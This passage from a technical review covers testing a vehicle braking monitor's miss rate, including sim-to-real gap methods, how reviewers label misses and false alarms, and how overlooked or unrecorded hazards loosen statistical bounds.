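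The method does not work when misses are rare. If the braking monitor caught all of 500 road hazards and all of 2,000 simulated ones, both estimated miss rates would be zero, and so would their calculated errors. The simulator would pass at any tolerance, even if it never reproduced a hazard that the monitor misses. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a small road sample will usually contain no failures and that a simulator that also produces none could pass. To show that a simulator is faithful, they would combine the test results with evidence about its physical models and development, in a Bayesian argument that they leave to future work. They also point out that similar failure rates can come from entirely different failures.

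Testers could compare late alarms instead of misses, since late alarms are common enough to count. But this would still not check whether the simulator is accurate when the monitor doesn't recognise a lorry at all.

### Methods that measure the gap

Other researchers measure the gap between simulation and reality in how a system moves or perceives, then design or verify the system with that gap as a margin of error. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) did this for a small wheeled robot in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*. They compared a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator that includes random disturbances. For each of many combinations of position and command, they ran the simulator 1,000 times and compared the average result with the model's prediction. They then fitted a function that limits the difference for all positions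 and commands, assuming that the random variation is bounded and that nearby positions give similar results.

A controller designed without allowing for the randomness collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. A new one that allowed for the measured gap had no collisions in 1,000 runs, so the rule of three puts an upper bound of 0.3 percent on its collision probability from that starting point. The stated guarantee of 95.95 percent covers only the average path, which can pass safely between two obstacles even when individual runs hit one or the other. The paper's own formula also gives about 57 percent, not 95.95, for the printed variances and tolerances, so at least one printed value is probably wrong. The whole comparison is between a model and a simulator, which Sangeerth and colleagues assume is close to reality. They plan to use real data later.

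In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) test whether a system's verification still applies when the system moves to a new environment. They divide the system's possible states into tiles and collect 100 or 200 position estimates in each, over 100,000 for each of their two examples. From these they calculate a confidence interval for the frequency of each size of error. A verification program then finds the lowest probability of safe behaviour that these intervals allow. In the new environment, they collect more data (1,000 runs in one example and 50 in the other). For each tile, they then calculate the probability that the new error frequencies lie inside the old intervals.

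In the first example, four unchanged environments scored between 0.65 and 0.78, and ten strongly altered ones scored zero. The test left out smaller alterations because it was unclear which group they belonged to. Those smaller alterations matter most for a monitor that may miss only 1 hazard in 10,000. With 200 samples in a tile, an error that never appeared could still occur 1.5 percent of the time.

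The overall score is the median over all tiles. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data made the lowest score unreliable, but the median can stay high even when almost half of the tiles are wrong. If the braking monitor's night-time hazards filled 1 percent of the tiles and were completely unlike the model, the score would hardly change. The method also assumes that the new runs are independent draws from the new environment, and so far it works only for systems with few variables.

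*SPiDR* (2025) gives an upper limit on the distance between simulated and real motion. Part of this limit shrinks as the number of samples grows. Another part depends on how much different versions of the simulator differ, and more samples don't remove it. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to become the other. A small shift is harmless for most hazards, but it can turn an alarm that was just in time into a miss, so this distance alone does not bound the miss probability.

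*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses data from the real system to decide whether a candidate is safe. Collecting more data doesn't let an unsafe candidate pass, except through the permitted statistical error. A larger gap between simulator and reality reduces a candidate's guaranteed safety margin, which raises the maximum amount of real data its test may need. Similarly, the braking monitor's test plans required longer tests for a monitor closer to the limit. The paper's approach is probably the soundest way to use a simulator for very low miss rates, because simulation errors then make the work slower and more expensive but don't weaken the bound. However, the "real" systems in the paper's experiments were also simulations.

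### How reviewers recognise a miss

Even when the hazards are real, someone has to decide whether the monitor's output was right. In the invented log in Salako and Muhammad's 2026 study, assessors do this by applying their safety condition with a rule that doesn't depend on the monitor's output.

If the monitor allowed the vehicle to continue and nothing else intervened, reviewers can label the monitor's decision by what happened next. The miss in the log is labeled this way, because the recording shows that the vehicle violated the condition after the monitor allowed the proposed path. If the monitor intervened, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so reviewers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, using only data from before it. They identify the false alarm in the log from such a reconstruction.

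Salako and Muhammad cite several precedents. An American field trial of connected vehicles recorded the cars' data ten times a second with synchronised video, and classified the results as valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts or correct silences. Another group recorded simulated drives and replayed them with the monitor switched on. A third reconstructed drives on public roads and also modelled how other road users might have reacted. Such reconstructions depend on a model, so they can reintroduce simulator errors by producing wrong labels.

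Identifying a miss can also require reconstructing what would have happened without human intervention. If the monitor stays silent and a human safety driver brakes, the recording shows a safe outcome, and a reviewer who looks only at the outcome will wrongly record a correct "allow". Running the monitor in shadow mode, where it records its decisions but can't brake, removes its influence on the outcome but not the driver's.

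Small errors can change how a borderline case is labelled. In the log, the false alarm and the miss have the same closing speed, and the gaps to the object differ by only 1.5 metres, so a recording error of that size could turn one label into the other. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that when people label the same image differently, no amount of training can remove the resulting error. If careful reviewers disagree about 1 hazard in 1,000, a claim of 1 miss in 10,000 depends on whose labels the assessor uses.

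False alarms can also inflate the hazard count. If a third of the 29,956 hazards counted as caught by the braking monitor were false alarms, the test contained only about 20,000 demands, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises to 1 in 6,700.

### Misses that reviewers overlook

Salako and Muhammad do not model uncertainty in the labels, but the effect of overlooked misses is easy to calculate. Let s be the share of misses that reviewers notice. If the monitor misses a hazard with probability p, reviewers record a miss with probability s × p, and the zero-failure bound applies to that product. Therefore

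p ≤ 3/(s × n)

For the braking monitor:

| Share of misses that reviewers notice | Bound after 29,956 hazards and no recorded miss | Hazards needed to show 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 90 percent | 1 in 9,000 | 33,300 |
| Half | 1 in 5,000 | 59,900 |
| 10 percent | 1 in 1,000 | 299,600 |

If reviewers overlook half of all misses, the true miss probability may be twice the reported bound, and testers cannot tell this from the log. Testers can compensate by testing more hazards if they know what share of misses reviewers notice. They can estimate this share by planting known misses among the recordings. If reviewers find all of 59 planted misses, testers can have 95 percent confidence that reviewers notice at least 95 percent of misses like those. The planted misses must be as hard to spot as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange for a kind of miss that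 nobody has noticed yet.

The effect of labeling errors depends on whether the error rate refers to misses or to all labels. The earlier calculation for a stop-sign camera allowed 1 label in 1,000 to be wrong. If every wrong label hid a miss, that would add 1 in 1,000 to the braking monitor's miss probability, which is ten times the limit. A longer test would not reduce this addition.

### Hazards that no sensor recorded

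Some hazards never reach a reviewer because no sensor registers them. Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes steps into the road at night and the car passes a metre away, but no sensor registers a person. The monitor missed a hazard, but the log shows an empty road, so it contains no record of the demand or the miss.

If a share h of hazards leaves no record, the real miss probability can be as high as

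(1 − h) × miss probability among recorded hazards + h

If a braking monitor's log omits 1 in 1,000 hazards, the monitor could miss 11 hazards in 10,000 even though the log supports a bound of 1 in 10,000, because it may have missed every unrecorded one. Even a billion logged hazards without a miss would not rule out an overall miss rate of 1 in 1,000. The monitor is also likely to miss the hazards that go unrecorded, especially if the log comes from its own sensors.

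To put an upper limit on h, testers need another source of data, such as laser scanners beside the road or recordings from other cars. Comparing two sources gives an estimate of how many hazards neither recorded, but only if their failures are independent, which they may not be because darkness or heavy rain can affect both. Collisions are harder to overlook, and collision reports include even misses that no sensor recorded. But the reports give only a loose limit on misses, as the fleet mileage showed, and for unrecorded hazards even that limit depends on the guess that one miss in ten ends in a collision.
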